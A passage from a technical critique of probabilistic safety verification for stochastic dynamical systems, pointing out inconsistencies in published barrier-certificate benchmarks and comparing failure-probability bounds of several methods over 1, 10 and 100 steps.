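| 15 | 0.85 | 147 s | 0.96 | 4 | 0.3 s |
| 20 | 0.82 | 149 s | 0.90 | 6 | 7 s |

Twenty simple polynomials are evidently easier to find than one complicated one. The tightness of the bounds is less clear, because the paper writes the noise distribution as $N(0, 0.01)$, where 0.01 could be the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance, a state that starts at 0.1 is outside the safe set at step 15 with probability about 0.10, so a certified safety probability of 0.96 cannot be valid. If it is the standard deviation, the bounds can be valid, but they are all extremely loose, because the true failure probability is below $10^{-20}$.

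A second benchmark, a Van der Pol oscillator, has a worse problem, because either its printed model or its safety certificate is wrong. The reported probability of safety is 0.99 over 15 and 20 steps, where safety requires both coordinates to stay between −7 and 7. But the initial set includes the point (5, 5), from which the printed equations move the second coordinate to −7.5 in one step. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so failure from that point is practically certain.

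Time-varying barriers also suit moving obstacles, since each $B_i$ can have its own unsafe set. With $i$ steps left, that set should be the obstacle's position at time $T-i$, but the printed theorem uses its position at time $i$, which reverses the obstacle's motion. The optimisation problem grows with the horizon. For a car with four state variables, the computation took 345 seconds for five steps and 721 seconds for ten. None of the benchmarks contains a neural network. A network could be included by bounding it linearly on each cell, as in the 2022 work on fixed barriers, but this would multiply the number of constraints by the number of cells.

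### The example at three horizons

The next table lists the bounds for the running example. The values for the interval chain and the finer mixture at $T = 100$ are extrapolated from their growth per step. The best fixed barrier is built from the average exit time, which is known only numerically.

| Method | $T=1$ | $T=10$ | $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure probability (numerical) | 0.00006 | 0.0107 | 0.12 |
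| Truncation with worst case | 0.00006 | 0.90 | $1-10^{-16}$ |
| Deviation bound, $L=0.75$ | 0.0007 | 0.42 | vacuous |
| Mixture, 60 cells, marginal bounds summed | 0.00006 | 0.98 | vacuous |
| Mixture, 60 cells, failed state | 0.00006 | 0.205 | vacuous |
| Mixture, 1,200 cells, failed state | 0.00006 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Interval Markov chain, 40 cells | 0.00007 | 0.016 | about 0.2 |
| Quadratic barrier | 0.0625 | 0.625 | vacuous |
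| Cosh barrier | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| Best fixed barrier, $\eta+\beta T$ | 0.0013 | 0.013 | 0.13 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the horizon. At one step, the mixture is exact and the bound from the best fixed barrier is about twenty times too high. At a hundred steps, the barrier bound is within 10% of the true value, because for most of the horizon the loop fails at the steady rate that the bound applies from the start. The 60-cell mixture is vacuous by then, and even with 1,200 cells nearly half of the mixture's bound is approximation error. A comparison at a single short horizon, such as the ten steps common in barrier benchmarks, is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would compare over a full flight.
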